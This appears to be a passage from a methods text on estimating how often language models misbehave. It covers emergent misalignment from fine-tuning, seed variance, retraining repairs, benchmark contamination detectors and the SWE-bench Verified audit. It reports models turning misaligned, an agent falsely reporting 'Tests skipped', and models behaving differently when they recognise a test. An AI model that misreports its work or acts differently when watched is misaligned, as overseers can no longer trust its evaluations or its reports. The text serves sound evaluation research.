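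The model's results on the refusal test barely changed, so an evaluator who checked only whether it still refused harmful requests would have concluded that the fine-tuning had no side effects. Testing only on the training topic can also miss side effects. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful data from 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summaries), and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. If a model was trained on bad medical advice, prompts that ask for financial advice may therefore reveal more misalignment than prompts that ask for summaries of medical texts.

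Rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study defines "misaligned" differently. Askin and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, set the alignment limit at 50 and discard answers that score below 30 for coherence. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied its threshold from 50 to 90. The absolute rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same for all four models and all three tasks. So a change measured with the same judge and threshold is more trustworthy than the rate itself.

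### Sampling seeds and training seeds

Two kinds of random seed affect these results. The sampling seed determines which reply a finished model gives, so changing it gives another draw from the same checkpoint. The training seed determines such things as the order of the training examples, so changing it gives a different checkpoint with a different rate of the measured behavior.

If a developer repeats the same training procedure with independent seeds, the resulting checkpoints are exchangeable, because nothing distinguishes the third run from the first. The rate of misaligned answers in each checkpoint is then a draw from a distribution determined by the training procedure. To show that "this checkpoint gives misaligned answers 6% of the time", the developer needs many samples from that checkpoint. The claim that "fine-tuning on insecure code causes misalignment 6% of the time" is about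 the average of the distribution, so supporting it requires many training runs.

The variance formula for prompts applies here, with training runs in place of prompts. Suppose the rates of different runs average 6% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (both figures are invented), and ignore differences between questions. The table shows how the precision of an estimate from 2,400 samples, in percentage points, depends on how the evaluator divides the samples among runs.

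| Design | Standard error for the checkpoints tested | Standard error for the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 2,400 samples | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 runs, 800 samples each | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 runs, 200 samples each | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 24 runs, 100 samples each | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Tan and colleagues used the second design. Their method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaves it out when the model is in use. This is meant to make the model connect the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it in general. For each setting, they trained three models and asked each model each of the eight questions 100 times at temperature 1. If a checkpoint's rate is 5%, its 800 answers give a standard error of about 0.8 points, but the three models provide only three observations of the method in each setting.

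Their error bars come from the variation between the three runs, which is the right source, but they are too narrow. The published code resamples the runs' rates with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. With three runs, all three draws pick the lowest rate with probability $1/27$, or 3.7%, and the same holds for the highest. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the "95% interval" runs from the lowest rate to the highest. Three independent runs all fall on the same side of the median rate over all possible runs a quarter of the time, so the interval contains that median only 75% of the time. An interval based on the t-distribution, which allows for the small number of runs, would be 2.5 to 2.9 times as wide.

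This matters little for Tan and colleagues' main conclusion, because the reduction was large and appeared with three different training sets, but it matters more for estimating how often the method fails. If one training run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that a set of three runs will include no failures.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten GPT-4.1 models on a data set in which 90 answers fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters. They then asked each model its name 1,000 times. Inoculation failed in one model, which they left out of the later analysis. When the system prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the remaining models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the standard error for one model is at most 1.6 percentage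 points, so nearly all of this spread comes from the training seeds. An average over the nine models covers only successful runs. Someone who trains one model this way also needs to know the chance of failure, and with 9 successes in 10 the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 55% to over 99%.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained nearly all of their 12 open-weights models with two seeds and scored 720 completions from each from 0 to 10. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure rather than secure code lowered its average score by 3.06 points with one seed and by 4.42 with the other. Only this model and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Three others showed a significant effect with only one seed, and the paper classifies their misalignment as "inconsistent".

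That label may overstate how much the seeds matter. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the effects were 1.34 (p = 0.205) and 2.29 (p = 0.010). The p-values imply that the difference between the two effects, 0.95, has a standard error of about 1.4. Although only the second effect is significant, this is no evidence that the two runs differ. To measure the spread between seeds, an evaluator has to compare the runs with each other rather than each run with a significance threshold.

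Some studies do only one fine-tuning run per data set. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small model on bad medical advice, another on risky financial advice and a third on dangerous sports advice. Out of 1,344 answers from each model to 168 prompts, they counted 360, 464 and 367 misaligned ones, respectively. The financial model clearly has the highest rate on those prompts, but with one run per data set, we can't tell whether financial advice generally causes more misalignment or this run happened to turn out worse. The rates also depend on the prompts, since the medical model's rate was 38.9% on another nine prompts, compared with 26.8% on the 168.

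### Whether further training reverses the change

A developer who finds a side effect may try to remove it by training on good examples. The 2026 evidence suggests that this often lowers the measured rate of the side effect, but that a low rate afterwards is easy to misinterpret.

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models again, on aligned answers from each of the 12 combinations of topic and task. Most of these repairs brought misalignment on a broad set of 240 prompts to nearly zero, even if the repair data came from a different task than the harmful data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an exception, a kind of further fine-tuning that reduced the misalignment caused by two data sets but had no effect on misalignment from bad medical advice. The proposed explanation is that this training only helps if the harmful fine-tuning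 damaged the skill it restores.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested GPT-4.1 models of three sizes. After training on wrong answers to trivia questions, the largest model had a harmfulness score of 0.80, and retraining on correct answers lowered it to 0.18. The smallest model scored 0.21 after training on insecure code and 0.23 after retraining on secure code. Vaugrante and colleagues drew ten replies to each prompt and kept only the most harmful one, so these scores are not rates of harmful replies. A model that gives a harmful reply 10% of the time would give at least one harmful reply among the ten on 65% of prompts.

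The repair data can also differ from the harmful data in ways unrelated to harm. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions during this process. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. An evaluator who saw only the first result might have concluded that repair prevents a model from being misaligned again.

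Other work suggests that repair can be fragile. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repaired models became misaligned faster when trained on the harmful data again, and faster still if the original harmful training had been long. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented misalignment during one pass through the harmful data, but misalignment returned when training continued. A rate measured after the repair or after the first pass therefore doesn't predict the rate after further training.

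Dubiński and colleagues show that the rate of misaligned answers after repair can also depend on the prompt. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When they added a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only about ten misaligned answers, from three training runs with 100 answers per question. The effect was much clearer when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on one after the other. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3% with the Python prompt and below 0.4% without it.

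The same thing happened with a control from the original study. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on that data and confirmed that the misalignment rate was near zero on the standard questions, but it averaged 7.1% when they worded the questions like the training requests. After a repair, an evaluator should therefore sample with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the harmful training data, and report the two rates separately.

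### Audits of successive versions

New releases usually involve far more training than these experiments did, so there is even less reason to expect rates to carry over. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open-weights families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions per test and three prompt templates. Between one generation and the next, scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points, up or down, and got worse in 47.5% of cases. Qwen's accuracy on the truthfulness test rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

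For comparison, Fan and colleagues simulated scores as fresh random samples from one fixed rate for each family on each test, and got an average change of 2.22 points. But their actual tests used the same 200 questions every time and always took the most likely token. An unchanged model would have given almost exactly the same answers, so the observed change on those questions is real. The simulation is more useful as a rough guide to how much scores might change with new questions.

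The average covers 40 changes, but they come from only eight transitions in four model families. Calculated from the published scores, the average change is 3.7 points for Mistral, 8.3 for Gemma, 8.6 for Yi and 11.3 for Qwen. The published 95% interval for the overall average, 7.57 to 9.12 points, reflects the number of questions. If the four families were a random sample of all model families, which they aren't, the interval would run from about 3 to 13 points. In three of the eight transitions the newer model was also larger, and one of those three compares two sizes of Yi that were released together. The audit is good evidence that a score shouldn't carry over to the next generation without a new test, but it gives only a vague idea of how much scores usually change.

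Fan and colleagues name a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) as the closest precedent. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that never did would score zero. They also pointed out that the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped even correct code from running directly.

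Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. The second figure is close to the 50% a model would score on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. Both sides could agree that GPT-4's propensity to answer "prime" had changed greatly in three months, but they disagreed about whether it had lost a capability, which the original test could not settle.

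### Reusing data from an old checkpoint

Suppose an evaluator found 10 false reports in 1,000 samples from the old checkpoint and has 4 in 100 from the new one, with the same prompt, settings and judge. They could discard the old data, pool the two sets, or count each old sample as a fraction $a$ of a new one. Statisticians call the last option a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the old data to the power $a$. With a uniform prior, $x_0$ events in $n_0$ old samples and $x$ in $n$ new ones, the posterior is

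$$\text{Beta}\big(1 + a x_0 + x,\; 1 + a(n_0 - x_0) + n - x\big)$$

| Treatment of the old data | $a$ | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0 | $5/102 = 4.9\%$ | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Counted at one tenth | 0.1 | $6/202 = 3.0\%$ | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| Pooled | 1 | $15/1102 = 1.4\%$ | 0.8% to 2.1% |

Pooling gives the narrowest interval, but it assumes that the update left the rate unchanged. If the rate were unchanged, 4 or more of the 14 false reports would fall among the 100 new samples only about 3% of the time. Discarding the old data is safe, but it wastes useful information if most updates change the rate little.

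The discount should reflect how much the rate is likely to have changed. Let $\tau$ be the typical size of a change between checkpoints. As a guide to the new rate, the old frequency has a sampling variance of $p(1-p)/n_0$ plus a variance of $\tau^2$ from the update. It is therefore as informative as $a n_0$ new samples, where

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + n_0\tau^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)}$$

For a rate near 1% and 1,000 old samples, $a = 0.1$ corresponds to a typical change of about 0.9 percentage points. The same $a$ would be too high for a much larger old data set. With the same $\tau$, old data can never be worth more than about 110 new samples, but $a = 0.1$ would count 100,000 old samples as 10,000 new ones.

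The best source for $\tau$ is a record of how the same behaviour changed over earlier, similar updates. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts by Williams and colleagues, more than half of the rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model, which would justify a heavy discount. A few steps of training on an unrelated task might justify a lighter discount, but emergent misalignment shows that even a narrow training set can cause a large change.

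The evaluator should fix the discount, or a rule for calculating it, before seeing the new results. Otherwise a developer who needs a rate below 2% can find a reason to pool after seeing the three estimates in the table, and a critic can find a reason to discard the old data. If nobody fixed the discount in advance, reporting all three estimates is better. More new samples also make the choice of discount less important. With 40 false reports in 1,000 new samples, discarding the old data gives 4.1% and giving them one tenth of the weight gives 3.8%, although pooling still gives 2.5%.

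A hierarchical model can estimate the typical change from the results of several checkpoints instead of assuming it. For training runs that differ only in their seeds, the evaluator can treat each run's log-odds as a draw from one common distribution, as in the hierarchical models for prompts. Successive versions are not exchangeable, because version 4 is usually more like version 3 than like version 1. A better model for them sets each version's log-odds to the previous version's plus a random change. Two checkpoints give only one change, too little to estimate how large changes usually are, so the prior would largely determine the estimate.

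The assumed distribution of changes also matters. In the replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, the rates of 0.2% after secure code and 7.5% after insecure code differ by 3.7 in log-odds. If most earlier updates had moved the log-odds by about 0.5, a normal distribution would assign almost no probability to a jump of 3.7 and would pull the new estimate down towards the old rate. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the old data influence the estimate when the new results are similar to them, but have little effect when the new results are very different.

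## Contamination by test material

When fine-tuning changes a model's propensity, an evaluator can measure the new rate by drawing new samples, but this may not work if the training data included the test. Contamination occurs when training on test items, or on text about the test, changes how a model responds to the test. The weights are fixed once training ends, so repeated replies to one prompt are still i.i.d. But the test prompts are no longer exchangeable with new prompts from the same population, because the training data included the test prompts but not the new ones.

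Suppose a model recognises half of 200 test prompts and never makes a false report on them, but makes false reports 4% of the time on the rest. The average rate on the test is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$$

With 100 samples per prompt, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, even if the evaluator correctly treats prompts as the unit of analysis. More samples narrow the interval around 2%, but users whose prompts the model has never seen get false reports 4% of the time.

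The results for individual prompts offer a hint of contamination. A prompt with a 4% rate of false reports has only a 1.7% chance of showing none in 100 samples, so about 100 prompts with none would stand out. But the same pattern would appear if half the prompts gave the model no reason to lie, so the evaluator needs evidence beyond these counts to tell the two explanations apart.

### Testing for the published order

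Creators usually publish a test set as a file with its items in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may learn the order along with the items. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use this in a permutation test that shuffles test items instead of samples. If the creators shuffled the items before publication, every order had the same chance of being the published one. A model that never saw the file may still assign higher probability to some orders than to others, but the published order is no more likely than any other to be one of them.

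The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Join all the items in the published order and calculate the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items $m$ times and calculate the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Add one to the number of shuffles that score higher than the published order, and divide by $m + 1$ to get the p-value.

With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 1%. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into shards, usually 50, and shuffle the items only within each shard. For shard $i$ they calculate

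$$s_i = \log P(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log P(\text{shuffled order})$$

and use a t-test to check whether the $s_i$ are above zero on average. This can give much smaller p-values for the same amount of computation.

To see how sensitive the test is, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The sharded test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the seven sets that appeared at least ten times, every p-value was below $10^{-10}$. In further runs, the test started to detect sets at around four copies.

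"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" reports tests of four public models on eight benchmarks, which found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. With 31 tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of contamination.

The method needs the model's probabilities for a text that the evaluator supplies, which many commercial interfaces don't return. It also detects only verbatim copies in the published order. If a developer shuffled the items before training, or trained on paraphrases or translations, that training wouldn't make the published order more probable than any other, even if the model learned the answers.

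The test can falsely indicate contamination if the published order was never random. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) found that LLaVA-OneVision, a model that processes images and text, assigned a higher probability to the published order of a pathology test than to other orders (p = 0.002). They found the same for BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016), an older general model they chose because it was unlikely to have seen medical test questions. The file groups questions by source slide, which can make the published order more predictable even to a model that has never seen it. The effect disappeared in both models when Xu and colleagues put the questions in an arbitrary order.

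A second older model, InstructBLIP, showed no preference for the published order of the pathology test, so Xu and colleagues might have reported contamination if they had used only InstructBLIP for comparison. This result also weakens their strongest finding on the three main benchmarks, that Qwen2.5-VL prefers the published order of a radiology test (p = 0.0005, or 0.0135 after correction for 27 tests). Neither older model showed that preference, but the pathology test shows that an older model can lack a preference for an order that is predictable to other models.

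### Testing for unusually similar replies

The second method needs only sampled text. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, start from the idea that training on an item concentrates the model's replies around the answer it memorised. Their method, called CDD, draws one reply $s_0$ by greedy decoding and 50 replies $s_1, \dots, s_{50}$ at temperature 0.8. It then counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each sample into the greedy reply. With $\text{ED}$ for this edit distance and $l$ for the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens, the concentration is

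$$\text{Peak} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le 0.05\,l\big]$$

For replies of 100 tokens, a sample counts as close if it needs at most five edits. CDD labels the item as leaked if more than 1% of the samples are close, so one close sample out of 50 is enough.

Dong and colleagues tested CDD on models with about 7 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on test items up to 20 times. CDD correctly classified 71.5% of the coding items and 70.6% of the mathematics items, more than any other method they tried. It also worked when the training data contained rewritten versions of the items, which the order test would miss.

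The check's weakness is that replies can be similar for reasons other than contamination. Dong and colleagues argue that two samples will rarely share the same 100 tokens if each token has an average probability of 0.95, and $0.95^{100}$ is only about 0.6%. But at 0.99 per token the figure is 37%. A capable model can therefore look contaminated if it gives a high probability to one way of writing a routine function. The coding agent in the two-token example gives its greedy reply, "Tests skipped", 79.5% of the time at temperature 0.5, so it would fail the check without any training on the prompt. A model that always refuses a harmful request with the same short sentence would also fail.

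Dong and colleagues tested ChatGPT with a stricter rule, which flags an item if more than 20% of the samples match the greedy reply exactly. It flagged 24% of the HumanEval programming problems for the June 2023 version and 41% for the November version, but none of a set of problems published after the training data ended. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT solved only 6% to 8% of the new problems, compared with 61% to 72% of HumanEval, and a model that can't solve a problem tends to give varied wrong answers. A rewritten HumanEval is a fairer comparison. The rule flagged 10% to 11% of those problems, which suggests memorization of the original wording, although ChatGPT also solved fewer of them than of the originals.

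Dong and colleagues also propose a correction that discards samples within two edits of the greedy reply, removes duplicates, and scores the rest. After 20 exposures to the test items, one model's success rate had risen from 21.9% to 93.0%, and the correction lowered it to 30.8%. When the evaluator is estimating a propensity, however, discarding the most likely reply changes the quantity being estimated. The two-token agent was never contaminated, and its propensity to report falsely at temperature 1 is 32%. If the evaluator discards every "Tests skipped" from its replies, the rate of false reports among the rest is $0.32/0.44$, or 73%.

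### How detectors perform on other models

Later tests of CDD gave much worse results. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, fine-tuned small models on known test items and let CDD use whichever threshold worked best. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, CDD's accuracy exceeded 55% in only 7 of 27 conditions (guessing would give 50%). A simple check based on the probability the model assigned to the test item exceeded 55% in 26. With one copy of each item in the data, CDD was close to guessing in all nine conditions. The models had learned from the items without memorising a particular answer, so their samples still varied.

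Contamination is even harder to detect in models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained four such models on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked reasoning. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 percentage points. CDD had a 50% to 56% chance of ranking a seen question above an unseen one, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers drew eight replies per question instead of 50, which may explain part of CDD's poor performance, but most methods that use token probabilities did little better. The models had also become more confident on similar questions outside the training data, so seen and unseen questions looked alike.

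Later training can also hide contamination that was once detectable. Wang and colleagues contaminated a model, then trained it on clean questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The detectors became less accurate, but the model kept most of the benefit of contamination. It averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data in both stages. Other signals may help detect contamination that happens during reinforcement learning itself. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method based on the model's uncertainty about each token and reports a gain of up to 30% over existing detectors.

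*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three other methods on 25 models. One raised false alarms when the comparison texts differed in style or topic, another needed more data than a normal benchmark provides, and the third could only roughly indicate where the training data came from. Overall, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

A report of "no contamination found" is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how much the method could have detected. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive an approximate answer. Let $e$ be the difference between a detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. With $m$ items and a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest share of seen items that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting is about

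$$\frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

For 200 items and a difference of half a standard deviation, this is 35%. An audit like this would probably detect the contamination in the 200-prompt example, where the model recognises half the prompts, but would often miss it if the model recognised a fifth. Drawing more replies to each item doesn't increase $m$, because all the replies to one item reflect the same exposure. The formula is only a rough guide, since Shihab and colleagues found that the sample sizes it gives were wrong in all nine settings they checked directly.

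### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a capability test of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 with the help of human reviewers, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests.

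OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies about each task. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's identification number.

Memory could also help on tasks with faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report did not call for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Contamination could therefore explain a rise of that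 size, though the audit doesn't show that it did.

OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious faults, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Sixty-four runs give a fairly precise estimate of how often o3 passes a task's hidden tests, but for the faulty tasks this is not the same as how often it repairs the bug.

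The search for memorised solutions shows that the models can recall some of them. It doesn't show how often memory affects an ordinary attempt, because GPT-5 adapted its questions until it got an answer. OpenAI gives neither a count of contaminated tasks nor a corrected score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

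### Leaked tests of behaviour

All these studies concern tests of knowledge or skill, where contamination usually raises the score. In a propensity test, contamination could raise or lower the rate, depending on what leaked.

| What the training data contained | How it could change the measured rate | Would new scenarios of the same type help? |
|---|---|---|
| The test scenarios | The model reproduces a response it learned for that scenario | Yes, if they differ enough from the old ones |
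| Transcripts of models taking the test | The model imitates what those models did, good or bad | Partly, because the imitation may spread to similar scenarios |
| Articles about the test | The model learns what evaluators are looking for | Probably not, because that knowledge applies to every scenario of the type |

The third case is the hardest to detect. Articles about a test contain neither its items in order nor a standard answer, so neither the order test nor CDD can detect them. Both methods also need care when the scenarios themselves have leaked. For example, PropensityBench's tasks come in families, so an auditor should shuffle whole families rather than single tasks. CDD would not distinguish a memorised refusal from an ordinary one.

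Exposure to test material makes the estimate wrong only to the extent that the model behaves differently on the test than elsewhere. If exposure changes the model's behaviour everywhere, that change is an ordinary side effect of training. For example, if a model lies more often to everyone after reading thousands of transcripts in which agents lie about their work, fresh prompts will show the higher rate, and that rate is the model's real propensity.

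### Recognising a test without having seen it

A model can also infer from the prompt that it is being tested, for example because a company in the scenario has a placeholder name or the evidence of a crime turns up too conveniently. This doesn't require memory of the item, so a new prompt can have the same problem.

A model can also recognize a test in some replies to a prompt and not in others. Suppose that in each reply it has an independent 50% chance of concluding that the scenario is a test, in which case it never misbehaves, and that it otherwise misbehaves 4% of the time. The outcomes are then i.i.d. with a 2% rate of misbehavior, and a reader who sees only the outcomes can't tell that misbehavior depends on whether the model recognized the test.

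Evaluators can count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing misbehaviour rates between replies that mention a test and those that don't is also unreliable. If the most artificial prompts provoke both more suspicion and more misbehaviour, the replies that mention a test could show a higher rate of misbehaviour even if suspicion itself lowers it.

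Changing a model's recognition that it is being tested, while keeping the prompts the same, is more informative. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 by altering a model's internal activations. This weakened the behaviour associated with recognising a test and made the outputs more like those in ordinary use. The result is good evidence that recognition can affect what evaluators measure, although the altered model is a new configuration and the alteration may have other effects.

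The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model said it was being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. This shows how seriously evaluators take the problem, but not how far the measured rate was from the true one. Evaluators also can't assume that the measured rate is always too low. Järviniemi and colleagues varied a related factor, whether anyone would review the model's actions, and found that the effect was inconsistent between environments.

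### Fresh, private and paired prompts

Writing new prompts for each evaluation prevents a model from remembering particular items. However, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that regularly renewed tests need continuous maintenance, and that no detector can guarantee that a test will stay uncontaminated. New items can also be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified after finding much less contamination in it, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

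Keeping the prompts private lets evaluators reuse them, but outsiders can't check the prompts' quality. An evaluator who tests a commercial model also has to send the prompts to the provider, so privacy depends on the provider not training on them.

A model may respond differently to old and new prompts because the old ones leaked into its training data, or because the prompts differ in other ways. If it makes false reports in 2% of replies to the old prompts and 4% of replies to the new ones, that difference alone doesn't establish contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that items written after a model's training data ended differ from older ones in topic and vocabulary, so the two sets are not exchangeable even without contamination.

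One check is to give both sets of prompts to a model trained before the old ones were published. If it shows the same gap, the gap probably comes from the prompts themselves rather than from contamination. But such models are often unavailable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined data from 12 models on 11 benchmarks, and for 9 of those benchmarks, none of the models predated the benchmark. The paper's main finding, stated in its title, is more reassuring for someone who only wants to rank models than for someone who needs an absolute rate.

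Test creators can avoid the problem by planning the comparison in advance. For example, they can write 400 prompts, publish 200 chosen at random, and keep the rest private. The random choice makes the two halves exchangeable before publication, so a later difference too large for chance must come from publication. A permutation test that shuffles the labels "published" and "private" gives a valid p-value.

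The comparison can still be imprecise if rates vary greatly between prompts. If a tenth of the prompts have a rate of 40% and the rest 1%, as in the earlier example, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points with 100 samples per prompt. A 2-point drop in the rate caused by contamination could easily go unnoticed.

Writing the prompts in matched pairs, and publishing one from each pair at random, makes the comparison more precise. If the rates within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. But if the two prompts in a pair are too similar, training on the published one will also change the model's behaviour on the other, and the difference between their rates will understate the contamination.

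Neither design shows whether a model recognises the whole set as a test, because the private prompts look as artificial as the published ones. Recent messages from real users, such as those Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts, are less likely to look like a test. They may also be too recent to be in the model's training data, provided the developer keeps them out.
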